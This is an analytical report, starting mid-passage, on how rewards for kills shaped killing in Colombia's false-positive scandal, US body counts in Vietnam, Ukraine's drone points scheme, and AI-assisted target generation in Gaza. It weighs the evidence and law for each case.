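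They tested this on 893 municipalities from 2000 to 2010. Their count of false positives comes from CINEP, a Jesuit research centre that collects reports from the press and from clergy in remote areas. The count is cautious, with 1,513 victims between 1988 and 2011. They measured the weakness of courts by the share of complaints against public officials that concerned the judiciary in 1995–1999, before the rewards began. They also traced the rank of each brigade's commander, partly from archived copies of the army's website. The army had grown so fast that it put colonels in charge of brigades, a job it had previously kept for generals. Colonels had the most to gain, since promotion to general is the hardest step in a Colombian officer's career.

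The average municipality had 0.010 false-positive incidents a year before 2003, 0.132 from 2003 to 2008, and 0.007 after that. Incidents in which government forces killed real guerrillas or paramilitaries rose only from 0.41 to 0.44 when the rewards came in. During the reward years, false positives rose more where courts were weaker and where colonels led more of the brigades. Weak courts had no detectable link with the killing of real fighters, which is hard to explain if the false-positive victims were collateral damage.

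The estimated effects are small compared with the thirteenfold rise in false positives. Acemoglu and colleagues calculate that replacing every colonel with a general would have cut false positives by 6 to 7 percent, and that raising every court to the best level would have cut them by about 10 percent. Neither change would have altered the killing of real fighters by much more than 2 percent. The method compares municipalities with one another, so it cannot measure any effect the rewards had on the whole country at once. It is better at explaining where the murders were concentrated than why they increased. The case that rewards caused the increase relies more on the timing, the leaked documents and the soldiers' testimony.

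Acemoglu and colleagues say that their estimates are not causal. The finding about colonels is also the less secure of the two, because it shrinks by 30 to 50 percent when they allow each municipality its own trend and loses statistical significance without the control variables. The end of the killings does not isolate the effect of the rewards either. In 2008 the press exposed the army's murder of 22 men from Soacha, a town near Bogotá. The government then withdrew the rewards, dismissed senior officers and set up a special unit of prosecutors. In terms of the model, R fell and q rose at about the same time.

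In one brigade, kill counts affected soldiers' careers. Colonel Borja, who led a special unit there, confessed to 57 false positives. He said that the brigade's commander, Colonel Peña, wanted it to rank first in rebels killed and set killing goals, and that men who missed their quota had to leave. When General Jorge Salgado took over the brigade, he investigated the reports and dismissed Borja. Reported killings fell from 181 a year to 60.

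In the Colombian case, the check came from inside the army. Philip Alston, a UN special rapporteur, wrote in 2010 that estimates of impunity for alleged killings by the security forces ran as high as 98.5 percent. That implies a discovery rate as low as 1.5 percent, and in the illustrative model murder becomes worthwhile once the rate falls below 9 percent. Officers may also have lowered the rate themselves, since case studies describe them corrupting or obstructing investigators. Complaints against the judiciary rose in areas with more colonels during the reward years, although unusual figures for 2002 make this result less reliable. Colombia got little in return, since guerrilla attacks fell no faster where commanders had the strongest reasons to respond to the rewards.

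### The body count in Vietnam

The US Army in Vietnam measured success largely by the number of enemy dead. Acemoglu and colleagues quote histories of the war that describe "production quotas" for units and a system of credits and debits for their officers. One soldier remembered that men with confirmed kills got three days at the beach.

The most disputed case is Operation Speedy Express, which the Ninth Infantry Division carried out in the crowded Mekong Delta from December 1968 to May 1969. The division claimed 10,899 enemy dead and lost 267 Americans. It captured 748 weapons, about one for every fifteen enemy dead it claimed. In *A My Lai a Month* (2008), the journalist Nick Turse draws on Army files, old interview notes and new interviews with veterans. He concludes that pressure for high body counts led troops to kill civilians on a far larger scale than at My Lai, the village where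 US troops killed more than 500 people in 1968.

Nobody has a reliable count of the civilians killed. The figure writers take most seriously is "as many as 5,000", which an unnamed US official gave to Kevin Buckley and Alex Shimkin of Newsweek in the early 1970s. The National Liberation Front, the guerrillas' own organisation, claimed 3,000 for the first four months. An anonymous sergeant wrote to the Army's chief of staff in 1970 of 120 to 150 murders a month, but he based this on an assumption that a tenth of his brigade's body count was wrongful. Not Even Past's *Kill Anything That Moves*, a favourable review of Turse's later book, goes beyond the official's figure and calls the nearly 11,000 dead "mostly civilian".

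The US command in Vietnam told Newsweek that it could not substantiate the claim that a considerable proportion of the dead were civilians. It said that many were unarmed guerrillas. Kulik and Zinoman (2014) argue in *Misrepresenting Atrocities* that Turse's book distorts the history of the war.

The shortage of weapons is a warning sign but doesn't establish how many civilians died. Troops could have invented bodies, and some fighters may have been unarmed. Buckley and Shimkin's sources said the guerrillas had plenty of weapons, which weakens the command's explanation. According to the sergeant, troops had to hand in any weapon they reported, so his unit would claim that the weapons had been destroyed by bullets or lost in a canal, even in the season when many canals were dry. Hospital records are more useful because they don't depend on the body count. US firepower had injured 76 percent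 of the 1,882 war-wounded civilians treated at one provincial hospital during the operation. This proves heavy civilian harm but doesn't establish motive.

Turse's evidence on motive includes documents from the time as well as memories. An internal review for the Army's acting general counsel in 1970 noted that an officer's career could depend on results in Vietnam. It concluded that when units also tied leave and decorations to the body count, troops would come under almost irresistible pressure to shoot indiscriminately, or at least to count all Vietnamese casualties as enemy ones. The statistics for Speedy Express cannot be used to distinguish people shot to raise the count from people who died by accident and were then reported as enemy dead.

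Testimony suggests that soldiers did both, mostly by accepting weaker evidence. The sergeant knew of no direct order to shoot civilians, but he described helicopter crews who hovered over a man in a field until he got scared and ran, then shot him for running. Major William Taylor recalled that Colonel Ira Hunt, a senior officer in the division, identified people in a rice paddy as guerrillas because they wore black pajamas, which Taylor had thought farm workers also wore. Rules like these treat a weak clue as positive identification, so the operator in the model would report near certainty about a man who was probably a farmer.

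Louis Janowski, an adviser in the Delta, described the end result in a 1970 report on other helicopter missions. He believed that if 8 percent of an area's people were guerrillas, about 8 percent of those killed were too. If he was right, the crews selected targets no better than chance.

Commanders could also get around the remaining checks. According to the sergeant, an artillery observer would refuse to fire on a village because the map marked it as populated. The battalion commander would then falsely declare that the unit was in contact with the enemy, and the observer would fire.

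Hunt denied that anyone killed civilians to raise the count, and said the division did its best to protect them. In a 1974 book, he and Julian Ewell, the division's commander, rejected the charge that they had been "obsessed with body count". Two of the officers who contradict them had feuded with Ewell over the division's policies, and some of the witnesses were speaking almost forty years later. But the letter, the internal review and Janowski's report all date from 1970 and were written for official readers.

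### What can offset the reward

The simple model leaves out several reasons why most soldiers do not shoot farmers to earn a few days' leave. One is conscience, supported by professional norms. Suppose the operator would give up 27 points to avoid killing a civilian, even if nobody found out. With a 5 percent chance of discovery, the threshold rises from 33 percent back to 83 percent in the first version, and from zero to 80 percent in the second.

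Some officers in the Ninth Division had norms of this kind. Robert Gard, who commanded its artillery, told Ewell that it was unwise to shell a village from which mortar fire had come. Major Edwin Deagle warned Ewell that the division would kill a lot of civilians. The operation went on, and in April 1969 the Army promoted Ewell to a larger command. Subordinates' norms can restrain the fire they control, but have much less effect when the officer who decides on promotions wants a high body count.

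Fear of prosecution depends on q, so it restrains people only if someone investigates. Turse found no record that the Army court-martialled any member of the division for killing civilians during Speedy Express. In 1971, Army criminal investigators tried to identify the sergeant, partly to keep his complaints from reaching a critic in Congress. Senior officials then closed the inquiry.

Scarce ammunition also makes people more careful. If the unit loses 3 points for each shot, the first threshold rises from 33 to 67 percent at the same low chance of discovery. When undiscovered wrongful kills earn the reward, though, the same loss raises the threshold only to 9 percent. Scarcity makes a crew choose the shots that earn the most points, which protects civilians only if killing them earns fewer. But soldiers have reasons to fire on doubtful evidence even when nobody rewards them, because a fighter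 who escapes may kill their comrades.

The Colombian and Vietnamese cases also do not apply equally well to remote strikes. The Colombian soldiers knew that their victims were not guerrillas, and they had to handle the bodies to fake a battle. A drone crew cannot plant a rifle on a body, and its video may contradict a false report. The Colombian evidence makes it plausible that rewards can lead soldiers even to murder when courts are weak, but it does not show how often a crew unsure of its target would fire too soon.

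That second failure, in which a crew settles for weaker evidence, is closer to what witnesses described in the Delta. It would also be harder to prove, because the report of a mistaken strike can look the same as the report of a sound one. Colombian investigators, by contrast, found a victim with his boots on the wrong feet and guns that nobody had fired.

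## Does Ukraine's points-for-kills system reward careless or unlawful attacks?

Ukraine's drone units earn points for the Russian soldiers and equipment they hit, and spend the points on more drones. They must prove each hit on video. Soldiers' accounts show that the points influence what crews attack. It is harder to tell whether the points also make crews careless about the law, because the government holds the footage and has classified the current point values.

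### From the strike to the new drone

The programme, officially called Army of Drones Bonus, began as a trial in August 2024, according to *Ukraine's drone war gets gamified* (Shevko, 2025). Soldiers call it *ye-baly*, a pun on "e-points" and an obscenity. In a typical claim, a pilot steers an FPV drone into the target using its onboard camera. Denys N., a pilot, explained that the crew needs both the FPV drone's footage of the approach and footage from a second drone showing the result. The unit uploads both recordings to Delta, the military's system for tracking the battlefield. The crew gets no points if the camera feed cuts out too early or the second drone is busy directing artillery.

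Analysts then check the claim. BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points* describes a team in Kyiv that reviews thousands of hits a day and classifies each as "hit" or "destroyed", which earn different numbers of points. Staff from the digital ministry and the state communications service originally did the checking. In July 2025, the government announced that Brave1, the state agency that runs the online market where units spend their points, would also verify hits and award points (Litnarovych and Frolova, 2025, *Ukraine Launches Combat E-Points System*).

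At first, units converted points into cash. Since August 2025 they have been able to order directly from manufacturers on Brave1 Market, and the state pays. The defence ministry puts the average delivery time at 10 days, according to dev.ua's *The Ministry of Defense explained the step-by-step algorithm for obtaining equipment*. Earlier in 2025, Captain Oksana Rubanyak, who commands a drone company, complained of six-month waits.

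### What a dead, wounded or captured soldier earns

Officials often change the point values. The most detailed public list of values for soldiers comes from the New York Times. DT Next's *Gamifying the war* reprints it, and LaPresse (2025), an Italian news agency, reported it on 31 October. In May 2026, NDTV repeated the values for killing and wounding, citing The Times.

| Reported | Killed soldier | Wounded soldier | Captured soldier | Source |
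|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | 6, up from 2 | not given | ten times a kill | BBC |
| October 2025 | 12 | 8 | 120 | DT Next |
| May 2026 | 12 | 8 | not given | NDTV |

The dates are not entirely certain. Shevko gives the original value of a soldier as 3 points and reports an increase to as much as 12 by June 2025. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Ukraine turns war into a video game*, a Washington Post report from May 2026, dates the doubling to the autumn. All of these accounts agree that the value rose. Russia was pulling its armour back from the front and sending small groups of infantry forward, so Ukraine raised the value of a soldier relative to a tank, which earned 40 points if destroyed and 20 if damaged.

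Capturing a soldier earns ten times as many points as killing one, partly because Ukraine can exchange him for one of its own prisoners. In Colombia, by contrast, captures counted for less than killings. At the October 2025 values, a pilot certain of a kill would earn more points on average by attempting a capture with more than a 10 percent chance of success, if a failed attempt had no downside beyond losing the kill. In practice, attempting a capture may be much riskier, since somebody has to lead the prisoner back across ground under Russian drone surveillance.

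The difference between 8 points and 12 is more worrying. If a unit can strike a wounded soldier again and claim the higher amount, it gains from an attack that Article 41 of Additional Protocol I forbids once he is too badly hurt to defend himself. The published values don't show whether a second strike raises the award. A soldier who gave his name as Dymytro told the BBC that units deliberately attacked Russian vehicles that were already disabled, to earn more points. That is usually lawful, though wasteful, and he did not describe anyone doing the same to wounded soldiers.

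### How points redirect attacks

Mykhailo Fedorov, who created the scheme as digital minister and later ran the defence ministry, told the BBC that when officials change the point values, "we can see how motivation changes". Soldiers describe the same effect, sometimes critically. Shevko recounts that when killing a soldier earned few points, some crews chased armoured vehicles and ignored infantry who were getting dangerously close. After that value was raised, the army officer Oleksandr Karpiuk complained that the scheme undervalued the most dangerous targets. He said killing a skilled drone operator earned 3.2 points at the time, far less than killing an ordinary infantryman.

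The defence ministry has since corrected this, and killing a drone operator now earns twice as many points as killing an infantryman, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine just doubled rewards for eliminating Russian drone operators*. The change makes military sense, because a dead operator can't launch more drones. It also gives crews a reason to decide that someone they can't clearly identify is an operator. Where operators work from houses in occupied villages, the higher reward could also make crews more willing to endanger civilians next door.

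Units also compete with one another. Some withhold intelligence from neighbouring units or move drones from quiet sectors to busy ones, and soldiers complained to the BBC about the time spent disputing hits. Colonel Yuriy Fedorenko, who commands one of the top-scoring drone units, blames a minority of selfish commanders, but he also describes two commanders who destroyed three vehicles together and each insisted that the other take the credit.

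These accounts establish that points change which lawful targets crews choose. They don't show that crews accept weaker evidence that a target is lawful, though soldiers would have less reason to tell a journalist about that failure.

### Growth and new rules in 2026

By mid-2025, more than 400 units had joined the points system, making up at least 90 percent of Ukraine's drone forces. Drones struck nearly 820,000 targets that year, according to Volodymyr Zelensky's office (President of Ukraine, 2026). About 240,000 of these were soldiers killed or seriously wounded, Fedorov said in hi-tech.ua's *Aviation, air defense, and snipers will get E-points for enemy damage* (2026).

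The rewards have grown quickly. Units had ordered equipment worth 8.5 billion hryvnias by about the start of 2026. Delo.ua's *Підрозділи ЗСУ за бойові бали замовили техніки на понад 33 млрд грн* reports that by June the total was over 33 billion, roughly $735 million, including more than 500,000 drones. Units can also earn points for reconnaissance, deliveries and evacuating the wounded, so a crew can accumulate points without attacking anyone.

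In March 2026 the defence ministry extended the points system to snipers, army aviation and the mobile teams that shoot down drones (Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, *Updated e-Points system*). In December the government made downing a jet-powered attack drone worth five times as much as downing an ordinary, propeller-driven Shahed (Бондаренко, 2026, *В пять раз больше мотивации*). Rewards for downing attack drones raise few of the concerns about restraint, because the target is a machine on its way to attack Ukraine.

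It is hard to tell how many attacks the points cause. Fedorov said in July 2025 that confirmed kills had doubled since the system's launch, but many units joined during those months and the supply of drones also changed. Ukraine claimed to have killed or incapacitated more than 35,200 Russian troops in April 2026, which The Philadelphia Inquirer attributes partly to the higher points value of a soldier and partly to Russia's high-casualty infantry assaults. Crews are under other pressures too. In December 2025 Robert Brovdi, who commands the Unmanned Systems Forces, set that month's target at 11,000 Russian soldiers, whom he called "worms", according to ArmyInform's *A Battalion of enemy infantry in one day* (2025).

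### How much of this is AI?

People pilot the drones in most of these strikes, and people in Kyiv check the videos. But some Ukrainian drones have more autonomy. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* dates Ukraine's first demonstrations of drones with machine vision, which lets software recognise objects in the camera image, to March 2024. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, describes groups of drones running software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer. A person marks the area to attack, and the drones then coordinate which one will strike and when.

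The link between AI-enabled weapons and the points is mostly inferred. The ministry's March 2026 rules include a multiplier for "innovative use of unmanned systems". An AI-guided strike might qualify, but the announcement does not mention AI. Ukraine also uses autonomous turrets, among other weapons, against the jet drones that now earn five times the points, so a unit with a turret could benefit from the new rate.

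Officials describe using the verified footage to compare how well different products perform and to decide what to buy, but it could also be valuable for training software to recognise soldiers and vehicles. Developers who trained a model on the footage would have to allow for selection bias, because it would include many successful attacks and few cases in which a crew looked at someone and decided not to attack.

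### The argument that video makes crews more careful

Chad Bird and Michelle Lukomski, both majors and lawyers in the US Army, defend the scheme in the Lieber Institute's *Ready Soldier One* (2025). They argue that requiring a crew to film its attack makes it prove that it hit a military objective. The footage is available to investigators, which should deter crimes, and it may show what precautions the crew took. It also helps Ukraine answer false accusations. Bird and Lukomski presume that only lawful strikes earn points, so a unit that wants better weapons has an interest in obeying the law.

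The evidence requirement probably helps units distinguish civilians from combatants. A second drone over the target provides another view of it, and a second person may notice that the man in the field is a farmer. Officers in Vietnam could claim a dead farmer as a guerrilla without showing anyone a picture, whereas a Ukrainian unit has to send Kyiv a picture to claim a kill.

The required footage shows the end of an attack. It may not show why the crew thought a building held soldiers, or whether anyone checked for civilians the day before. Recording an attack also doesn't always restrain the crew. A US helicopter's camera recorded throughout a 2007 airstrike in Baghdad that killed two Reuters employees. Bird and Lukomski mention that footage as an example of both the value and the ambiguity of such evidence.

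Bird and Lukomski concede that they don't know whether units have to submit all their footage. If units can choose, they could leave out a questionable attack, forgoing the points but facing no extra scrutiny. Bird and Lukomski also accept that the scheme may encourage more strikes in general, including strikes based on incomplete intelligence by units that want new equipment. They worry that points may trivialise killing, though they think remote warfare does this anyway.

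One argument that the scheme will not encourage hasty strikes is that Ukraine is short of munitions, so crews will not want to waste them. But successful units receive more drones, which gives them less reason to conserve. Low-scoring units still face shortages, but they also have the most to gain from a doubtful claim. Denys N. compared the scheme to football's Premier League, where a club that starts without the right equipment never catches up.

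Another problem is that it is unclear who decides whether an attack was lawful. The analysts the BBC met confirm that a hit took place and how much damage it did, but neither the BBC nor the ministry's announcement mentions a legal check. Brave1's chief executive, Andrii Hrytseniuk, describes the programme's philosophy as "The more you destroy, the more you receive". An agency with that outlook is well placed to catch exaggerated claims but less obviously suited to catching unlawful attacks. Bird and Lukomski note that the scheme does not appear designed to let leaders question operational decisions.

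Second, it is unclear whether a unit loses points for a wrongful strike. Bird and Lukomski do not discuss deductions. If a wrongful strike earns nothing, the unit loses only a drone and some time. A heavier penalty is needed to keep the threshold for firing high when the evidence is doubtful, and it has to come from commanders or prosecutors.

They also claim that buying through the market ensures that lawyers and security staff have vetted the equipment. But Litnarovych and Frolova report that units can order FPV drones without codification, the formal approval that adds a product to the military's records. Buying through an official site is therefore weak evidence that anyone has reviewed the equipment's legality.

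The law firm Proelium Law points out that the law of war judges each attack and does not regulate an army's internal incentives. On this view, points do not affect whether a strike is lawful. The firm leaves open whether they might influence a commander's judgement of proportionality. A lawful incentive scheme could do the most unnoticed harm by swaying that judgement.

### Has anyone linked points to an unlawful attack?

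The BBC, Shevko, and Bird and Lukomski report no unlawful attacks carried out for points. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes the most legally questionable case. In April 2026, an attack drone from the Spartan Brigade, part of Ukraine's National Guard, flew at a Russian soldier in a field. He noticed it only when it had almost reached him, threw his hands above his head and began to run. The video stops there. A second drone filmed his body, and the brigade submitted both recordings to the programme.

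The article does not call the attack unlawful, and the Washington Post could not verify the videos. Under Article 41, its lawfulness depends largely on whether the man was surrendering or trying to escape. He may also have been panicking, and the pilot may have had too little time to tell the difference or to turn the drone away. An investigator would want to know how many seconds passed and whether the drone could still have broken off, but an analyst who only has to confirm a kill can award the 12 points without finding out.

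The lack of a documented case is only modestly reassuring. A test like the one in Colombia would need a count of suspected unlawful drone attacks, compiled outside the military and matched with units' claims and the footage they withheld. If suspicious strikes rose after officials doubled the points for killing a soldier, and rose most in the units competing hardest for points, that would be real evidence against the scheme.

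### Is it a price on an enemy's head?

An older objection to rewarding kills rests on Article 23(b) of the Hague Regulations, the 1907 rules on land warfare, which forbids killing or wounding "treacherously" members of the enemy nation or army. US Army manuals have interpreted this as also prohibiting assassination, putting a price on an enemy's head and offering a reward for an enemy "dead or alive", but not as preventing attacks on individual soldiers or officers. This American interpretation does not bind Ukraine, but Ukraine's allies would find it awkward to ignore.

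The ban on bounties goes back to the Lieber Code, the rules that the US government issued to its troops in 1863. The Code condemned proclamations that declared an enemy an outlaw whom any captor could kill without trial. It also called rewards for assassination "relapses into barbarism" (quoted in the Lieber Institute's *Assassination in the Law of War*). In *‘Wanted Dead or Alive’*, Bicknell (2023) argues that the ban on outlawry comes from the Code and exists in neither treaty nor customary law. If he is right, the related ban on bounties also needs support beyond its repetition in military manuals.

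On a broad reading, the ban covers the points. The manuals refer to "an enemy" and do not require a named one. Ukraine has set a value for each Russian soldier, dead or alive, and units can use the points to buy goods worth money. Until 2025, they could also convert them into cash. A soldier's life therefore has a published price, as it does under a bounty, although the money goes to a brigade's equipment budget instead of a bounty hunter. This reading reflects the moral objection to making killing a source of income.

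On a narrow reading, the ban concerns treachery and outlawry. A public bounty invites anyone, including a person's servants or comrades, to kill him by any means, and it tends to deny him the chance to surrender. Ukraine's points go only to military units that are already allowed to attack enemy soldiers, and drone strikes are not treacherous merely because they are remote. The points system applies to any soldier of a given type and awards the most points for capturing him alive. Supporters of this reading can add that armies have long given medals, promotions and better equipment to units that fight well, and that a ban broad enough to cover the points might cover some of those rewards too.

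The narrow reading fits Article 23(b) better, because the article is about treachery, with no mention of rewards. The high points value of a prisoner also answers part of the old objection to bounties. But the argument depends on who receives the reward and for what. Paying a pilot personally for each dead soldier would look much more like a bounty, and paying a large sum for one named general would look even more like one.

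Some Ukrainian drone operators receive money for destroying equipment. In ArmyInform's *There are rewards in E-Points and monetary ones* (2026), the battalion commander Maksym Bohachuk said that operators regularly get these payments, depending on their unit's command, but he mentioned only e-points as a reward for killing enemy soldiers. A bonus for destroying a tank is not formally a payment for killing people, although the tank may have a crew inside.

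## What happened in Gaza when target output became the measure of success?

People who worked on Israeli targeting in Gaza say their superiors judged them by how many targets they added to the list. Each target counted before anyone attacked it, and so before anyone could find out whether it was the right one. Ukraine, by contrast, rewards drone crews for hits they can prove.

The war began on 7 October 2023, when Hamas, the armed group that governed Gaza, led an attack on southern Israel in which militants killed about 1,200 people and kidnapped around 240. Israel responded with a much faster bombing campaign than its earlier ones. Much of what is publicly known about the targeting comes from +972, an online magazine, and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call, whose reporters interviewed Israeli intelligence personnel on condition of anonymity. They published their first investigation,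 *‘A mass assassination factory’*, in November 2023.

### A unit built to produce targets

Israel's air force used to run short of targets in Gaza. Intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that, at 100 to 200 attacks a day, it had nothing of military value left to bomb after three weeks in 2014 and ten days in 2021. In 2019 the military created the Targeting Directorate (some reports call it the Targets Administrative Division), a unit of hundreds of officers and soldiers who use AI to produce targets faster.

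Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, told the Israeli news site Ynet in 2023 that the military had at times created 50 targets a year in Gaza. In the war of May 2021, he said, the new "machine" produced 100 in one day. The comparison exaggerates the gain because it sets slow years against days of war. The military attacked more than 5,000 targets in 2014, before the Directorate existed, so the older methods could evidently supply far more than 50 a year when needed. But the increase was real, and a senior officer told the Jerusalem Post in 2023 that the army could, for the first time, generate targets faster than it attacked them.

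In a 2026 study in *Big Data and Society*, Ori Schwarz examines this growth alongside a military doctrine that made enemy deaths a measure of performance. If commanders measure success by enemy deaths, targeting staff can contribute by supplying more people and places to attack. One member of the Directorate told +972 Magazine that the unit worked "like a factory", from a checklist, with no time to study a target in depth. Staff there thought that "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate".

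The most productive teams reportedly got days off. If so, they earned leave for entries in a database, whereas soldiers in Colombia and Vietnam earned it for bodies. The Israeli army has also used time off as an incentive in other work. According to Haaretz's *Israeli soldiers not allowed off shifts until they enter 50 Palestinian names*, commanders in the West Bank told soldiers at checkpoints that they could not go off duty until they had entered at least 50 Palestinians into a tracking system called Blue Wolf. That quota was for surveillance, not for selecting people to attack.

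The preference for new targets also appears in testimony that doesn't mention AI. In *How Israel is 'bombing Gaza blind' with old intelligence* (Trew, 2020), two air force servicemen describe the "bank" where the military stores approved targets until it needs them. Each target has an expiry date, after which researchers must find two new sources of intelligence before anyone may attack it. One serviceman said the military had too few researchers for the number of targets and rewarded them for finding new targets. Rechecking was "a hassle", and some targets went more than a year without a check. In wartime, planners picked targets from the bank whether or not they had expired.

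This is the same problem as with Holmstrom and Milgrom's builder. Superiors can count new targets, but rechecking an existing one adds nothing to the target bank and may remove a target from it.

A strike in November 2019 illustrates the danger. Three munitions hit a group of corrugated iron homes in central Gaza where about 20 members of the Abu Malhous family were asleep, killing nine people, five of them children. According to The Times of Israel's *IDF probing deaths of 8 family members in Gaza strike* (2019), citing military sources quoted in Haaretz, the site had been added to the target bank months earlier as infrastructure of Islamic Jihad, another armed group. Those sources said nobody had recently updated the entry or checked that the building was empty. The military told Trew that it had vetted the target several times, most recently days before the strike, and had expected no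 civilians to be harmed.

Even by the military's account, repeated vetting missed a family whose children, according to relatives, played outside all day. Neither account proves that researchers neglected this entry because they were busy looking for new ones. The servicemen took no part in the strike and cited it only as an example of a wider problem.

### How Gospel and Lavender find targets

Habsora, which means "the Gospel", recommends buildings and other structures to attack. The Israeli military said in November 2023 that it uses automatic tools to "produce targets at a fast pace". According to intelligence sources who spoke to +972 Magazine, Habsora's recommendations include private homes where suspected members of Hamas or Islamic Jihad live. Outsiders don't know exactly how it ranks buildings.

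According to Fortune (2024), summarising accounts from Israeli intelligence sources, developers trained Lavender on photos, phone data, communication patterns and social media connections of known members of the two groups. Lavender then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, based on how many characteristics they shared with those members. A man who is in a chat group with militants and changes his phone often would score higher than one who does neither.

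A score like this measures how closely a person resembles the training examples, so mistakes in those examples affect the scores of similar people. The training data included some civil defence workers, who do rescue work. Software trained to treat them as militants will tend to give other rescue workers higher scores too. Human Rights Watch (2024) also questions whether mobile phone location data is accurate enough to aim a strike.

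Somebody also has to decide which score makes a person a target. As an invented example, suppose the 10,000 people with the highest scores include 9,500 militants, and the next 10,000 include 7,000. A commander who needs a longer list can double it by lowering the cut-off, without changing the software or falsifying anything. The share of people on the list who are not militants then rises from 5 to 17.5 percent.

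Yuval Abraham revealed Lavender in an April 2024 report for +972, reprinted by Green Social Thought. He spoke to six intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war, according to Common Dreams. Abraham told Democracy Now! that they described another tool, "Where's Daddy?", which tracked people on the list and was meant to help the military strike them at home at night. One officer said that the military bombed men in their homes "as a first option" because a family's home was much easier to bomb.

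The figures in the dispute do not all have the same kind of source:

| Reported figure | Who supplied it |
|---|---|
| 50 targets a year in the past, 100 in one day in 2021 | Kochavi, on the record, quoted by +972 Magazine |
| As many as 37,000 people on Lavender's list | Anonymous officers, in the Lavender report; repeated by Democracy Now! |
| 90 percent accuracy when staff checked a sample | Anonymous officers, in the Lavender report |
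| About 20 seconds to review a target | An anonymous officer, quoted by Longreads (2024) |
| 15 to 20 civilian deaths permitted for one junior member | Anonymous officers, in the Lavender report |

The reviewer who spent 20 seconds on each target said he used the time mainly to confirm that the person was male. That check can catch a woman selected by mistake, but not a man whom the software has confused with a militant, or a male rescue worker whose data resembles a militant's. The National's later investigation, *Data-driven deaths* (2025), also describes 20-second reviews and reports that the military routinely ran its systems at confidence levels as low as 80 percent.

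### The officers' accounts and the military's reply

The Israeli military denies that its software decides whom to kill. It says Lavender is a database for cross-checking intelligence sources, not a list of people approved for attack. In a statement to the Washington Post, it called claims that its use of AI endangers lives "off the mark" and said the tools had, "if anything", reduced collateral damage and made a human-led process more accurate. An intelligence official told the newspaper that an officer has to sign off on every recommendation.

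These statements contradict the testimony less than they seem to. An officer can approve every recommendation while spending only 20 seconds on each. A database for cross-checking intelligence becomes a kill list if units treat its output as one. The anonymous officers say that the army gave sweeping approval to do that early in the war, without requiring anyone to examine the raw intelligence. Practice may also have varied. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that targeting procedures are believed to differ between sectors and commanders. An officer who describes careful review and one who describes a rubber stamp could therefore both be telling the truth.

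The two sides do disagree about whether the tools reduced harm to civilians, and neither has published evidence that would settle it. The military could release the number of recommendations that officers rejected, the error rate it found afterwards and the number of civilians killed in strikes that began with Lavender or Gospel, but it has not. The anonymous officers describe what they saw and did, but they have not produced the logs, and a handful of people cannot describe the whole campaign. +972 Magazine acknowledges that it has no data on how many militants the strikes on private homes killed.

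The testimony still deserves considerable weight because several officers gave consistent accounts against their own institution's interest, and some of their claims fit what the military said publicly. On 9 October 2023, its spokesman, Daniel Hagari, said that "the emphasis is on damage and not on accuracy", in +972 Magazine's translation. The estimates of time and accuracy are less reliable than the general account because they come from individuals' memories or from a check whose method no outsider has examined.

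### A reason for every target

Ori Schwarz argues that legal review, which is supposed to stop unlawful strikes, in practice worked together with the pressure to produce targets. In his account, military lawyers demanded a justification for each person or building, and AI was very good at finding justifications on an industrial scale.

Staff had been doing something similar by hand with high-rise buildings. The military classed certain towers, banks, universities and government offices as "power targets". Sources who had planned such strikes told +972 Magazine that the real aim was to shock Palestinian society into putting pressure on Hamas. But nobody could list a tower for that reason, because terrorising civilians is not a lawful purpose. One source said superiors asked staff to find high-rises with "half a floor that can be attributed to Hamas". Another said the air force would never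 hit a high-rise unless staff could define something in it as a military target.

A former intelligence official said that Hamas was everywhere in Gaza, so anyone who wanted to turn a high-rise into a target could easily do it. Where that is true, a rule that every target needs a military connection excludes very little, especially if software can search phone records, addresses and family ties for one. The air force's chief of staff told reporters that all of these attacks had a legitimate military target.

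The lawyers' questions could fail to expose a weak connection. One of the servicemen who spoke to Trew said that lawyers asked the team whether it thought a strike would be proportionate, and the team usually said yes. The lawyers did not examine how it had reached that answer. When they approved a strike, they were certifying the team's own opinion, and anyone who later questioned the strike would find a legal review on file. This kind of review mainly legitimises a strike that the staff already want. It could protect civilians only if the lawyer had the time and authority to examine the team's reasoning.

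Officers reply that the software made the procedure stricter by enforcing a rule that each target needs two sources, and that the AI did better than human analysts. This is a serious defence. The two-source rule existed on paper in 2020, when Trew's sources described staff ignoring expiry dates because rechecking was tedious. If the software locks a target until someone enters a second source, a tired researcher cannot skip that step.

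But the code can only check that the file contains two entries. A man's phone location and the list of people he calls may look like two sources, but both depend on the assumption that the phone is his. If he gave it to his brother last month, both are wrong. The rule isn't worth much unless the sources could contradict each other, as a phone record and an informant who knows the man could, and a person has to judge whether they are independent.

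More data also makes a second source easier to find. Sylvia (2025) describes a language model, reported by +972, that a secretive Israeli intelligence unit trained on Palestinians' intercepted Arabic conversations so that analysts could ask it about particular people. An analyst could use such a tool to discover that a suspect is innocent, but one judged by output has more reason to ask what links the suspect to Hamas, and a search through years of calls will usually find something.

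AI may well have outperformed analysts, as claimed, at the task it was given, since human researchers in 2020 were working with old files and too few drones. But without a published comparison on the same cases, nobody outside the military can say how large the improvement was. Even a large improvement would not show how the military used it.

### Why better accuracy can mean more mistakes

The number of wrong targets is the number of strikes multiplied by the error rate. Suppose human analysts are wrong about 10 percent of targets and support 100 strikes. Software halves the error rate but supports ten times as many:

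| | Strikes | Error rate | Wrong targets | Correct targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts alone (illustrative) | 100 | 10% | 10 | 90 |
| Analysts with AI (illustrative) | 1,000 | 5% | 50 | 950 |

The error rate has halved, but the process hits five times as many wrong targets because there are ten times as many strikes. To keep the number of wrong targets at 10, the error rate would have to fall tenfold, to 1 percent.

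A defender of the system would point to the last column, where analysts alone make one mistake for every 9 correct targets and analysts with AI make one for every 19. If the army needs to hit 950 military targets to win, the software spares civilians, because analysts would make about 106 mistakes without it and 50 with it. That argument is sound if military need determines the number of targets, but not if the list grows because the software can extend it. Opponents of the Israeli campaign believe the list grew for that reason. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024), which compares the opposing accounts, quotes the verdict of Renic and Schwarz that "target expansion, not refinement, is the point".

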